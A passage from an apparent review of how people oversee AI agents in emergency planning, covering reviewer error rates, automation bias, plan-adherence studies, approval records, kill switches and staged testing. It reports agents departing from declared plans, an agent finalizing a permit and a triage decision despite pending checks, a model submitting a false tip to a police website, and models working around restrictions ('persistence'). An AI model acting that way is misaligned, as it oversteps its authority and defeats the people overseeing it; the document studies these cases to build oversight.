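In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a coding agent's code, so they knew which ones each reviewer missed. Thirty-six people used the agent on six short programming tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a mistake that passed the checks in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

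Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent mistakes (39 percent). On 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the mistake, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases. But they checked something that the task made risky in only 40 cases, and only 35 cases produced evidence of the mistake. In five of those 35, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realize what it meant.

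One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Reviewers of emergency plans also need tests like this. Instead of asking whether the evacuation area looks right, they could ask which streets the plan would add if the river rose another half a metre, and compare the answer with the flood procedure.

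Beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the silent mistakes, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is a reason to choose reviewers of emergency plans for their knowledge of floods or chemicals rather than their skill with AI.

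Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went into the repair, so the gap doesn't show that participants would have caught the rest with five more minutes of reading.

Code is also easier to check than a plan because, as Reid and colleagues point out, programs can verify it and its errors appear quickly.

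### Automation bias, approval fatigue and lost skill

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine didn't detect it, as when a reviewer overlooks a care home because the agent left it out. They make a commission error when they follow the machine's wrong advice, as when a reviewer sends buses over a closed bridge because the agent listed it as open.

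Experts make commission errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. These differences combine the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. An agency that introduces its agent with a series of successful demonstrations may build the same kind of trust.

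*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how repeated requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment. It cites *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan this way saves time, but an agent can depart from its plan.

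*Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users, in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen also worried about subtle bugs that pass review, so a preference for fewer interruptions doesn't show that people catch more errors when they are interrupted less.

People can become less attentive when an agent performs well, even if it makes few requests. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

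Reviewers may also lose the skill that reviewing requires. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the machine takes over the routine work that kept operators in practice, but operators must still deal with its failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from several fields that link prolonged use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less vigilance. How fast this would happen to emergency planners is unknown. An agency can guard against it by having staff write some plans without the agent, for real incidents as well as exercises, and by not counting plan approvals as practice in planning.

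### Dispatchers with AI advice

Two randomized trials have measured how emergency dispatchers use AI advice on real calls. Neither involved an LLM agent or a written plan, but both studied professionals working under pressure.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied situations at two Swedish dispatch centers in which an ambulance became free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In a random half of these situations, a program marked the patient it rated most at risk, and a color showed the confidence level of that rating. The dispatcher then consulted the nurses and decided which patient would get the ambulance.

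The ambulance went first to the sickest patient, judged by later vital signs, in 68.3 percent of situations with the program and 62.5 percent without it, counting ties as correct. The trial included 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, and the result only just reached statistical significance. In simulated pairs of patients before the trial, the program alone would have chosen correctly 70.3 percent of the time. As far as those figures are comparable, staff gained most of the benefit the program could offer.

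Dispatchers in Copenhagen gained much less from software that monitored emergency calls and warned them of suspected cardiac arrests. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) showed dispatchers the warning for a random selection of the calls that the software flagged. Among 654 confirmed arrests, dispatchers recognized 93.1 percent with the warning and 90.5 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

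The dispatchers failed to recognize 22 arrests even though the warning was on their screen, but 82 percent of the warnings in that group were false. If dispatchers had obeyed every warning across the whole trial, they would have found 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 for each additional arrest. A service with plenty of ambulances might accept that, but where ambulances are scarce, some of those responses could delay help for somebody else.

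There is little other evidence of this quality. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, classified five studies as dispatch support, and only one of them was a randomized trial. In both trials described here, the dispatcher judged one recommendation at a time, whereas an incident plan contains dozens that depend on one another.

A simulated control room would be a good place to study how well people review whole plans. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which one group received AI suggestions and another worked from on-screen procedures. Researchers could replace the suggestions with evacuation plans, some of them wrong, to measure how well reviewers catch the errors, which emergency services need to know.

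### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who see the machine's answer first are more likely to agree with it. A reviewer can therefore commit to an answer before opening the agent's plan. In a flood, the reviewer might spend two minutes deciding which zones to evacuate, by which road, and what would change that decision.

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted medical images, saw the AI's assessment and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. If those effects held elsewhere, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 26 percent of the time, or 42 percent for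 students. These figures don't isolate the benefit of judging first, since they compare answers before and after the feedback. Writing down the first answer is still useful because the agency can check later whether the reviewer or the agent was wrong.

The coding study gives more direct support for using planted errors. After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They had fixed 28 percent of silent mistakes in that round and fixed 51 percent in the next. They checked about as often as before and their confidence hardly changed, but more of their checks exposed the mistake and they were better at recognizing it. The study had no group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain.

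The effect may also wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If it holds up, one training day a year won't be enough. Planted errors belong in exercises and old plans, since a forgotten one in a live plan could kill someone.

Layered summaries helped people find more errors in one study but not in another. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers a display that let them move from an overview of a multi-agent system's work down to single operations. The developers found more errors with it than with basic logs, and reported a lower workload. A similar idea didn't help people catch more errors in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study. The developers knew the system had failed and were looking for the cause,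 whereas participants in the other study had to decide whether anything was wrong. Layered summaries are therefore more likely to help people trace a known fault than decide whether to approve a plan.

The summary given to a person approving a plan should at least include the evidence against the plan. Wang and colleagues list controls that could have addressed most of the failures they studied. One is to have independent judges read the evidence that the agents ignored.

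None of these experiments tested a second reviewer, but the coding study's results allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Participants fixed 8 percent of the mistakes in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. At those rates, two independent reviewers would catch about 15 percent of the hard mistakes and 94 percent of the easy ones, an average of about 55 percent. Using the participants' average rate of 41.5 percent for both tasks would give about 66 percent, which is too high because two people who face the same hard mistake are both likely to miss it. The second reviewer should therefore have different knowledge or different sources from the first, like the safety officer and logistics chief who review an incident action plan.

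An agency with little money should probably start by planting errors in exercises. Even if this doesn't improve its reviewers, the agency will learn how many errors they miss and can then test the other remedies on its own staff.

### When the agent is better than its reviewer

A reviewer with a veto can also replace a good plan with a bad one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

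*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study published in *Science* that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. If physicians routinely replaced the system's answers with their own, many patients would be worse off.

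Whether a veto helps depends on how selectively the reviewer uses it. It raises the share of correct plans if

(1 − a) × v × h > a × f × (1 − h)

where a is the agent's accuracy, v is the share of wrong plans that the reviewer rejects, f is the share of right plans that the reviewer rejects, and h is the chance that the reviewer's replacement is right. The left side is the share of plans that the veto repairs, and the right side is the share that it spoils.

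When a is 80 percent and h is 47 percent, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more than about 4.5 times as likely to reject a wrong plan as a right one. A reviewer who rejects half of the wrong plans and 10 percent of the right ones raises accuracy slightly, to 80.5 percent. If the same reviewer rejects 20 percent of the right plans, accuracy drops to 76 percent. For an agent that is right 95 percent of the time, the required ratio rises to about 21.

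People can meet the lower requirement even if they couldn't have produced the answer themselves. With the ordinary action record, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants rejected 13 of 24 wrong answers and two of 24 right ones, so they were 6.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. The tasks were web searches, but the results show why knowing who plans better isn't enough to decide who should make the final decision.

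Microsoft compared physicians with the system instead of having them review its answers, so the comparison doesn't test a veto. Researchers can also check a diagnosis against a known correct answer, which an evacuation plan usually lacks. In a real flood, unlike in a simulated medical case, the reviewer may have facts that the agent can't get, such as a bridge closure that only the local road crew knows about.

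Whether overruling an AI helps also varies from one system to another. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared urgency ratings for children by nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with physicians' ratings. Nurses matched the physicians for 53.1 percent of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1 percent and Grok 3 for 47.0 percent. A nurse who freely overruled the AI might therefore do harm with ChatGPT and good with Grok. Because the study treated the physicians' ratings as correct, it can't show whether any system was better than a physician.

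The formula gives all errors equal weight, but in an emergency some are worse than others. A commander may reasonably reject several good plans to stop one that sends a crew under an unstable slope, provided the delay doesn't cause more deaths than the rejections prevent. An objection such as "The bridge closed ten minutes ago" gives the agent new information to plan with, while "I wouldn't have done it this way" is a much weaker reason to reject a plan if the agent usually plans better than the person objecting.

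## Supervising execution and changes to an approved plan

A plan that a reviewer correctly approved at 16:20 can be wrong by 16:40. A bridge closure is as good a reason to interrupt crews as to reject a draft. Checkpoints before release can't catch later changes, so someone has to keep comparing the plan with the incident until the work is finished.

### Why approval goes out of date

Approval covers one plan under one set of conditions. If the river rises faster than expected or a bus breaks down, the agent may replan, and crews then follow instructions that nobody has approved.

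Emergency services already limit approval by time, since an incident action plan covers a single operational period. That period may last 12 hours, which is a long time in a fast flood. If a plan depends on ten independent facts that each have a 5 percent chance of changing within an hour, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will change in that hour. In a real flood the changes tend to come together, because the same water closes the road and delays the bus. The plan may then hold for longer but fail in several places at once. A time limit is a useful backstop, but the approval also needs to lapse when a fact behind it changes.

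### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

An agent can also depart from a plan without announcing a new one. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens with three fairly small open-weight models. Each model wrote a plan, received it in its prompt, and then chose one action at a time based on what it had just observed. A program passed a run only if every planned step it could check appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take extra actions in between.

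The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, from the lowest to the highest of the three models.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 22–27 | 37–50 | 5–21 | 0–1 |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 28–45 | 25–39 | 13–31 | 9–13 |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 42–68 | 59–69 | 40–64 | 18–52 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench) | 12–25 | 13–26 | 4–16 | 6–21 |

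Longer plans match less often partly because they have more steps that must all match. A departure from the plan isn't always a mistake; for example, an agent that finds a mug in the first cupboard doesn't need to open the second.

The percentages are also less certain than they look. On 100 household runs, the program's agreement with two human raters was 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters' agreement with each other was only 0.35, so people also find it hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan. Emergency plans should therefore have steps that two people would judge the same way, such as "Bus 1 leaves the north stop by 16:30" instead of "support residents at the north stop".

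Oota and colleagues also tried software that controls how the agent works through its plan. These are the success rates for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No declared plan | 44.0% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the prompt only | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| Software enforces a fixed plan | 55.6% | 37.2% |
| Agent revises the remaining steps after each one | 63.3% | 39.5% |
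| Coordinator hands subgoals to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Agent carries out several plans and keeps the best result | 91.8% | 40.0% |

Including a plan in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the agent treated the plan as advice. The abstract highlights the rise from 48 to 92 percent on household tasks, but that gain depends on repeating a task and keeping the best attempt, which an emergency service can't do when it evacuates a town.

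On WebArena, however, enforcing a fixed plan lowered the same model's success rate from 47 to 37 percent, presumably because some plans needed to change once the agent saw the page. But on software repairs, the other two models did worse when they revised their remaining steps than when they followed a fixed plan.

A plan's apparent quality poorly predicted its success. An LLM judge scored the household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between score and success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans scored near the top, which tends to weaken a correlation, and a stronger judge's scores might predict success better. Current frontier models would probably also follow their plans more closely. Still, an agency shouldn't assume that an agent will keep to an approved plan because the plan is in its prompt. It is safer to have ordinary software release each approved task and to treat any revision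 by the agent as a proposal.

### Recording what the approval depends on

The commander can approve the assumptions along with the plan. In the earlier riverside evacuation example, suppose the commander approves a corrected plan at 16:20. It covers Zones A and B, gives each bus one job and sends a wheelchair-accessible minibus to the care home. The approval record might look like this.

| Assumption | What cancels approval | What needs new approval |
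|---|---|---|
| The river is below 5.0 m, the level at which water reaches the south stop | A reading of 5.0 m or more, or no reading for 15 minutes | Pick-ups at the south stop |
| Station Road is open | A closure reported by police or the highways crew | Every trip on Station Road |
| Three buses have drivers | A breakdown or a missing driver | That bus's trips |
| Crews have the approved version | Any change by the agent to a place, route, vehicle, time or message | The changed tasks and any that depend on them |
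| The commander approved the plan within the last hour | The clock reaches 17:20 | Tasks that haven't started |

A missing river reading cancels the plan's approval because a broken gauge and a steady river can look the same on a screen. A rise from 4.6 to 4.7 metres doesn't cancel it, because it wouldn't change any task. Requiring a new signature for every small change would cause approval fatigue.

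An ordinary program should watch for these changes, since an agent may continue despite evidence that it should stop. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, using simulated workplaces where a simulated user pressed them to act. In the scenarios with misleading background information, an LLM judge rated 77.9 percent of runs unsafe. One agent found in a building's records that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending, then marked the building's permit as complete anyway. Many of the models are old and human raters agreed with the judge only 78 percent of the time, so the exact figure says little about a current agent. But the permit case shows that an agent can read the right record and still fail to act on it.

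The plan also needs a safe default in case nobody answers a request for new approval. In another of Jia and colleagues' simulations, an agent finalized a triage decision while a clinician's confirmation was pending, and treated later review as a substitute for that confirmation. The safe alternative in that test was to draft a recommendation, send the clinician an urgent alert and leave the patient's status unchanged.

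Leaving things unchanged isn't always safe in a flood. A bus full of people, for example, shouldn't wait beside a rising river. The commander therefore has to choose the default for each kind of task in advance, while there is time to think. Here, loaded buses drive to a supermarket car park on the hill and empty ones wait on high ground. If no decision comes within ten minutes, residents at the north stop walk uphill to a church hall. Crews can do all of this without the agent.

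The commander needs a way to stop the agent even if it doesn't respond to instructions, such as a switch that cuts its access to the dispatch and alert systems. The switch won't recall a bus that has already left, so crews also need radios and a copy of the last approved plan.

### A road closes 20 minutes after approval

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16:20 | The commander approves the corrected plan. |
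| 16:40 | Police report water across Station Road. A program cancels approval for the trips that use it. |
| 16:41 | Bus 1, with residents aboard, heads for the supermarket car park. Buses 2 and 3 keep working, because their route is open. The agent delivers a timetable that it started at 16:39, and the program rejects it because it still uses Station Road. |
| 16:43 | The agent proposes a revised plan. The commander receives an alert but is on the radio to a rescue crew. |
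| 16:46 | The alert goes to the deputy, whom the commander has authorized to approve changes. |
| 16:50 | The deputy finishes the review and Bus 1 sets off again. |

The deputy sees five lines instead of the whole plan.

| Item | Approved at 16:20 | Proposed at 16:43 | Deputy's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 1's route | Station Road | Hill Lane, 12 minutes longer per round trip | Accept, after the highways crew confirms that a bus can use it |
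| Bus 3's job | South stop | North stop | Accept |
| South stop clear by | 17:00 | 17:20 | Accept |
| Care-home minibus leaves | 16:50 | 17:20 | Reject |
| Relief shelter staff | Station Road | Station Road | Change to Hill Lane |

Bus 1 had three round trips left and was due to finish at 17:30. The detour adds 36 minutes, so Bus 1 would finish at 18:06 without help. Moving Bus 3 solves that problem but slows pickups at the south stop. At the river's current rate of rise, water should reach that stop at about 17:30, so the change cuts the margin there from 30 minutes to 10. A deputy who saw only the new job for Bus 3 could easily miss the smaller margin.

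The minibus doesn't use Station Road, and the agent gave no reason for delaying it. An LLM that rewrites a whole plan to fix one problem can also change other parts. In a fresh copy of the full plan, the new departure time would look like any other entry.

The last line is included because the relief staff's instructions stopped making sense when the road closed, even though the agent did not edit them. A display that highlights only edited text would omit this line, so the program also has to list every task that depends on a changed fact.

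The interruption lasts ten minutes, including three spent waiting for a busy commander. The deputy's approval then needs its own record, which lists Hill Lane instead of Station Road.

### Who may speak in a shared workspace

The flood example has one agent and one reviewer at a time. In a control room, several agents and operators may share a chat while conditions keep changing. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes how such a workspace could support the staff of a nuclear power plant. The agents would read plant data, find procedures and prepare briefings, while licensed operators kept control of the plant.

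Each agent has a limited role. When an alarm changes, the alarm agent speaks, but it has to query the alarm system first and give the time of the reading. The procedure agent can quote the conditions for starting a procedure, but it can't claim that the plant meets them unless someone has checked current data. A reviewing agent challenges old readings and unsupported claims. Hildebrandt treats the rights to speak, summarize and recommend as separate permissions, and leaves commands to people.

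The software also controls when agents send messages. If every agent receives every message, several may answer at once and then reply to one another. An operator can instead send a question to one agent, which is useful when the order of answers matters or when an answer may affect an operational decision. An agent with nothing to add sends a short "pass" message with a reason, such as that the question is outside its role. Without this message, staff can't tell an agent that has checked and found nothing from one that has crashed, and may mistake silence for agreement.

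Interruptions are difficult because an agent works from a snapshot. While it is writing, it can't receive a new alarm unless the software cancels or restarts it. The late timetable at 16:41 was stale for this reason. Hildebrandt recommends time stamps, checks on the age of the data and a way to cancel an answer in progress.

Operators can pause the workspace, inspect the evidence and choose which agent responds next. In a flood, this pause shouldn't stop the program that monitors the river gauge from reporting.

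Someone who joins late shouldn't have to read the whole conversation. The deputy who joins at 16:46 needs to know what has changed since 16:20, what the agents disagree about and which decisions people have already made. Hildebrandt suggests testing whether operators who return after an absence can identify the plant's status, the unresolved issues and the decisions that need a person. The paper is a design proposal with no experiment, so it gives no evidence that these rules reduce errors. An agency could run the same test in an exercise by replacing the commander halfway through.

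### When the output runs directly

Some systems carry out instructions as soon as they write them. *Integrating Smart Fire Forecast with LLM-Powered Emergency Response* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *From Spark to Fire*) describes an agent for fires in buildings. A separate AI model turns readings from six temperature sensors into a map of the building. When a user asks a question about the fire, an LLM based on ChatGPT-4o writes a program to answer it, which the system runs automatically. If the program crashes, the agent reads the error message, rewrites the code and runs it again.

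Xie and colleagues argue that people don't have time to run such code by hand during a fire. They are probably right, and the programs in their demonstrations only calculate and display temperatures. The system also restricts the code's access to the computer. This protects the computer from a faulty program, but the program could still give a firefighter a misleading map.

The automatic repair works only for errors that stop the program. In one demonstration, the agent produced a map that colored areas above 90°C as hazardous, while the paper's reference plan uses 60°C to decide whether firefighters can enter a room normally. The map may have had a different purpose, but it would show a room at 75°C as non-hazardous when the reference plan would restrict entry. The program runs with either number, so no error message prompts a correction.

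With direct execution, the reviewer has to do most of the work before the emergency. Engineers and fire officers could approve a small set of programs with fixed thresholds and let the LLM choose among them. If none of the programs covers a question, the system could still run new code, but it should label the result as unchecked and show the threshold it used.

Programs that act on the outside world need stricter control. Suppose one sends an evacuation message to Zone A but crashes before sending one to Zone B. If the agent rewrites the program and runs it from the start, Zone A gets the message twice. The same repair to a program that dispatches ambulances could send two crews to one patient. The software therefore has to record which actions have already taken effect.

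An incident in July 2026, though not part of an emergency deployment, shows what can happen when an agent can submit information to a real public service. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given its model Claude Haiku 4.5 the job of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The submission was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached investigators.

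The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). Detecting and reporting it had taken 81 days. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found as minimal. In this case, spam marking at the receiving end limited the harm. An emergency service can't rely on such filtering, because its messages are supposed to get through.

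Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the two safest models in Jia and colleagues' simulations, with an overall unsafe rate below 10 percent. Even an agent with a low unsafe rate in tests needs supervision in real use. An agency should log every message, form and dispatch order the agent produces, and have a program compare each one with the approved plan before it goes out. Someone should also read the log during the incident, while corrections can still reach the recipients.

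Fortune reports that Anthropic describes most of the actions it disclosed as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Telling an agent in its prompt not to contact the public is therefore weak protection. An account without permission to send alerts is much harder to work around.

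## Testing an agent before live use and limiting its authority

Cutting an agent off from the alert system takes one change to an account, but deciding when to give it access is harder because someone has to judge how much evidence is enough. In October 2026, Angelidis and colleagues proposed a way to decide this for agents that map disasters from satellite images. Their proposal has five levels of authority and five stages of testing, and an agent moves up one level at a time as it passes the tests. They haven't tried it on an agent yet, but most of it also applies to emergency planning.

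### Five levels of authority

Each level is named for the person's role, which ranges from operating the agent like any other tool at the lowest level to only watching it at the highest. The planning examples below are illustrations, and the last column gives Angelidis and colleagues' view of the evidence for mapping agents.

| Level and person's role | What the agent does in crisis mapping | Example from emergency planning | Current evidence |
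|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Finds images and answers simple questions, and reports when no suitable image exists | Looks up which shelters have a generator | Partly supports it |
| L2, collaborator | Drafts a map for an analyst to edit, with its uncertainty marked | Drafts a task list that a planner reworks | Partly supports it |
| L3, consultant | Runs an analysis of several steps, with checkpoints | Draws an evacuation boundary, then a bus timetable, and stops for a check after each | Supports short sequences only |
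| L4, approver | Produces a finished map for a person to approve | Gives the commander a complete plan to sign | Doesn't support it |
| L5, observer | Acts without approval | Reroutes buses by itself when a road closes | Supports minor sub-tasks only, such as screening out cloudy images |

The level depends on what the person does as well as on the software. EpiPlanAgent, for example, returns a finished list of tasks. The system is at L2 if a planner reworks that list and at L4 if an official only signs it. If staff get busy and stop editing, the agent moves up two levels without being tested. An agency can watch for this by tracking how many drafts people change and how long they spend on each one.

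Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only assistive roles (L1 and L2). An agent that writes an entire plan exceeds those roles, even if a commander signs it.

They judge from published benchmarks, not from their own tests, that no agent has formally passed even the first stage, because no benchmark reports both consistency over repeated runs and abstention. The newest models in their data are from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. Later models are more consistent, which is a good reason to test them, but they still need to be tested.

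### Five stages of testing

| Stage | Setting | What the service measures | What allows promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some of them unanswerable | Accuracy, pass^k, abstention, calibration and cost per correct answer | Stable pass^k, and abstention above the service's threshold |
| 2. Replay | Past emergencies, with the images available at the time | Agreement with the maps that analysts delivered, evidence validity and time taken | Results within the service's usual quality limits |
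| 3. Shadow mode | Live emergencies, with nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful abstentions and analysts' time saved | Good results that last across types of event |
| 4. Supervised use | Normal work, with the usual quality checks | Share of outputs rejected and effort to correct them | Few rejections over a set period |
| 5. Conditional autonomy | Low-consequence sub-tasks only | Continuous monitoring for drift, meaning a change in performance over time | Nothing further; any drift ends the agent's authority |

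At the first stage, the agent attempts every task five times and gives a confidence level with each answer. Some tasks have no answer, for example because the object is too small to see in the image. In a version for emergency planning, testers might ask the agent for an evacuation boundary when the river gauge has been offline since noon. A good agent would refuse and name the missing reading.

The service can use those confidence levels to decide how many requests the agent should answer. For example, an agent that answers 20 percent of all requests incorrectly might be wrong on only 8 percent of the 70 percent it is most confident about. Staff would handle the other 30 percent.

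In shadow mode, the people writing the real plan shouldn't see the agent's version. If they do, they may adopt its ideas, which would inflate the agent's score when the two plans are compared.

A low rejection rate in the fourth stage can mean that the agent is good or that reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and this ambiguity matters more for plans than for maps. Reviewers in several experiments missed about half of the errors, so an agency should also measure how many planted errors its staff catch in exercises during the same period. If they catch few, a low rejection rate isn't a reason to promote the agent.

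An agent that fails a gate moves down a level. Angelidis and colleagues leave all the thresholds to the service, which is sensible because a wrong map does more harm in some places than in others. But a service that has already paid for a system will be tempted to lower them. It should write down the thresholds and the events that trigger demotion before the first test. One serious error that reaches crews could send an agent from L4 back to L2 until someone finds the cause. The agent should also repeat the earlier tests when it moves to a new version of the underlying model, since the old results describe a different agent.

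### What 60 clean replays prove

Suppose an agency replays 60 past incidents and finds no serious error in the agent's plans. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials, which here gives 5 percent. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a serious error in about one incident in 20. A service that used the agent on 200 incidents a year could see ten such errors. An agent that fails once in 50 incidents would have a 30 percent chance of passing the trial without a mistake.

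| Error rate the agency wants to rule out | Clean replays needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Few agencies have 299 large incidents in their archives, let alone 2,995, so replaying past incidents is a poor way to prove that an agent is safe. Replay is still a good way to reject a bad agent, because a few failures are enough.

The 5 percent bound is too low in several common situations. If the 60 incidents come from 12 storms and the agent handles every incident in a storm alike, the trial has only 12 independent cases and the bound rises to 22 percent. Running 12 incidents five times each has the same problem, because it tests consistency but adds no new incidents. If only five of the 60 incidents were chemical spills, the bound for chemical spills is 45 percent. If the panel reviewing the plans notices only half of the serious errors, the bound is nearly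 10 percent even if it finds none.

### Memory and imperfect reference plans

Another weakness of replay is that the agent may already know how the incident ended. Models learn from the web, which includes news stories, official inquiries and after-action reports about large disasters. An agent that replays a famous flood could put the boundary in the right place because its training data described where the water went. The public archives that Angelidis and colleagues recommend for replay are easy for services to use, but they are also easy for companies to collect as training data. The same researchers call for tests on events held back from the agent's development, but a service usually can't keep those events out of the underlying model's training data.

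The best way to keep an agent from remembering the outcome of a replayed incident is to use incidents that happened after the model's training ended or were never publicly reported. The agency also has to cut off web search during the replay, or the agent can look up the result. For older incidents, staff can change a decisive fact, such as which embankment broke. If the plan still protects the streets that flooded in the real event, the agent is probably relying on its memory of that event instead of planning from the changed facts.

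The past plan is also an unreliable standard for judging the agent's plan. Its writers worked in a hurry with partial information and may have chosen the second-best route. Scoring the agent on agreement would then reward it for copying their mistake and penalize it for finding a better route. A fairer test gives experts both plans, without saying which is the agent's, and asks them to look for serious errors in each using only the information available at the time. This also shows how often the human plans had serious errors, which the agency needs to know before it decides what rate to accept from an agent.

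The result of an evacuation plan is much harder to score than a hurricane forecast because the plan changes what happens. A forecast predicts where the storm's center will be in three days, and three days later anyone can measure how far off it was. The forecast doesn't affect the storm, so forecasters can score an AI model and a human on the same storm, many times each season.

A plan contains several forecasts that an agency can score, such as when the water will reach the bridge, how many residents will need a bus, and how long each trip will take. In shadow mode, the agency can record what happened in every incident, including small ones, and compare it with the agent's forecasts. An agent that keeps getting the bus times wrong isn't ready to write the timetable, even if experts approve of its plans.

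### Simulated emergency calls

Replaying past incidents can't show what would have happened if crews had followed the agent's plan. A simulation can at least produce a response to the plan, and it can create rare situations on demand.

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) simulates emergency medical calls with one LLM agent as the caller and another as the dispatcher. It covers 32 types of complaint, such as chest pain, and six kinds of caller, including a bystander who doesn't know the patient and a person who speaks another language. The simulated patients are created from hospital records. At each turn of the conversation, a classifier picks the most likely complaint and the system adds the matching official instructions to the dispatcher's prompt.

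Four physicians rated 100 of these calls. The dispatcher contacted the right other services in 94 percent of calls, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97 percent and gave advice in 91 percent. The physicians mostly rated the helpfulness of the advice 4 or 5 out of 5, but they rated the number of questions lower, giving it a 3 in 37 percent of calls.

The questionnaire behind those scores had no item on whether the dispatcher gave the call the right priority or whether any advice was dangerous. The physicians also differed significantly in how they rated contact with other services, the item behind the 94 percent. No human dispatcher took the same calls, so there is no baseline. LLMs also played the police and fire services, and the study based response times on the number of utterances rather than a clock. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no professional dispatchers served as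 raters and that a simulation can't fully reproduce the stress and noise of a real call.

LLMs played both the caller and the dispatcher, and both drew on the same medical knowledge base and real call transcripts. A simulated caller may therefore describe a stroke in roughly the words the dispatcher expects, though real callers often don't. An agency could reduce this problem by having people script or play some of the callers.

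Simulated calls are still useful for finding failures. Li and colleagues used them to identify two failure patterns, asking too many questions and settling on the wrong complaint too early. A tester could build on the second by having the simulated caller correct an important fact halfway through, which a fixed archive can't do, and checking whether the agent changes its plan.

### How a university team came to trust a simulation

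*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. This Carnegie Mellon study, by a different group from the one behind DispatchMAS, used LLM agents to simulate the crowd rather than the planners. It therefore can't show whether an agent writes good plans, but it describes in detail what persuaded practitioners to use a simulation.

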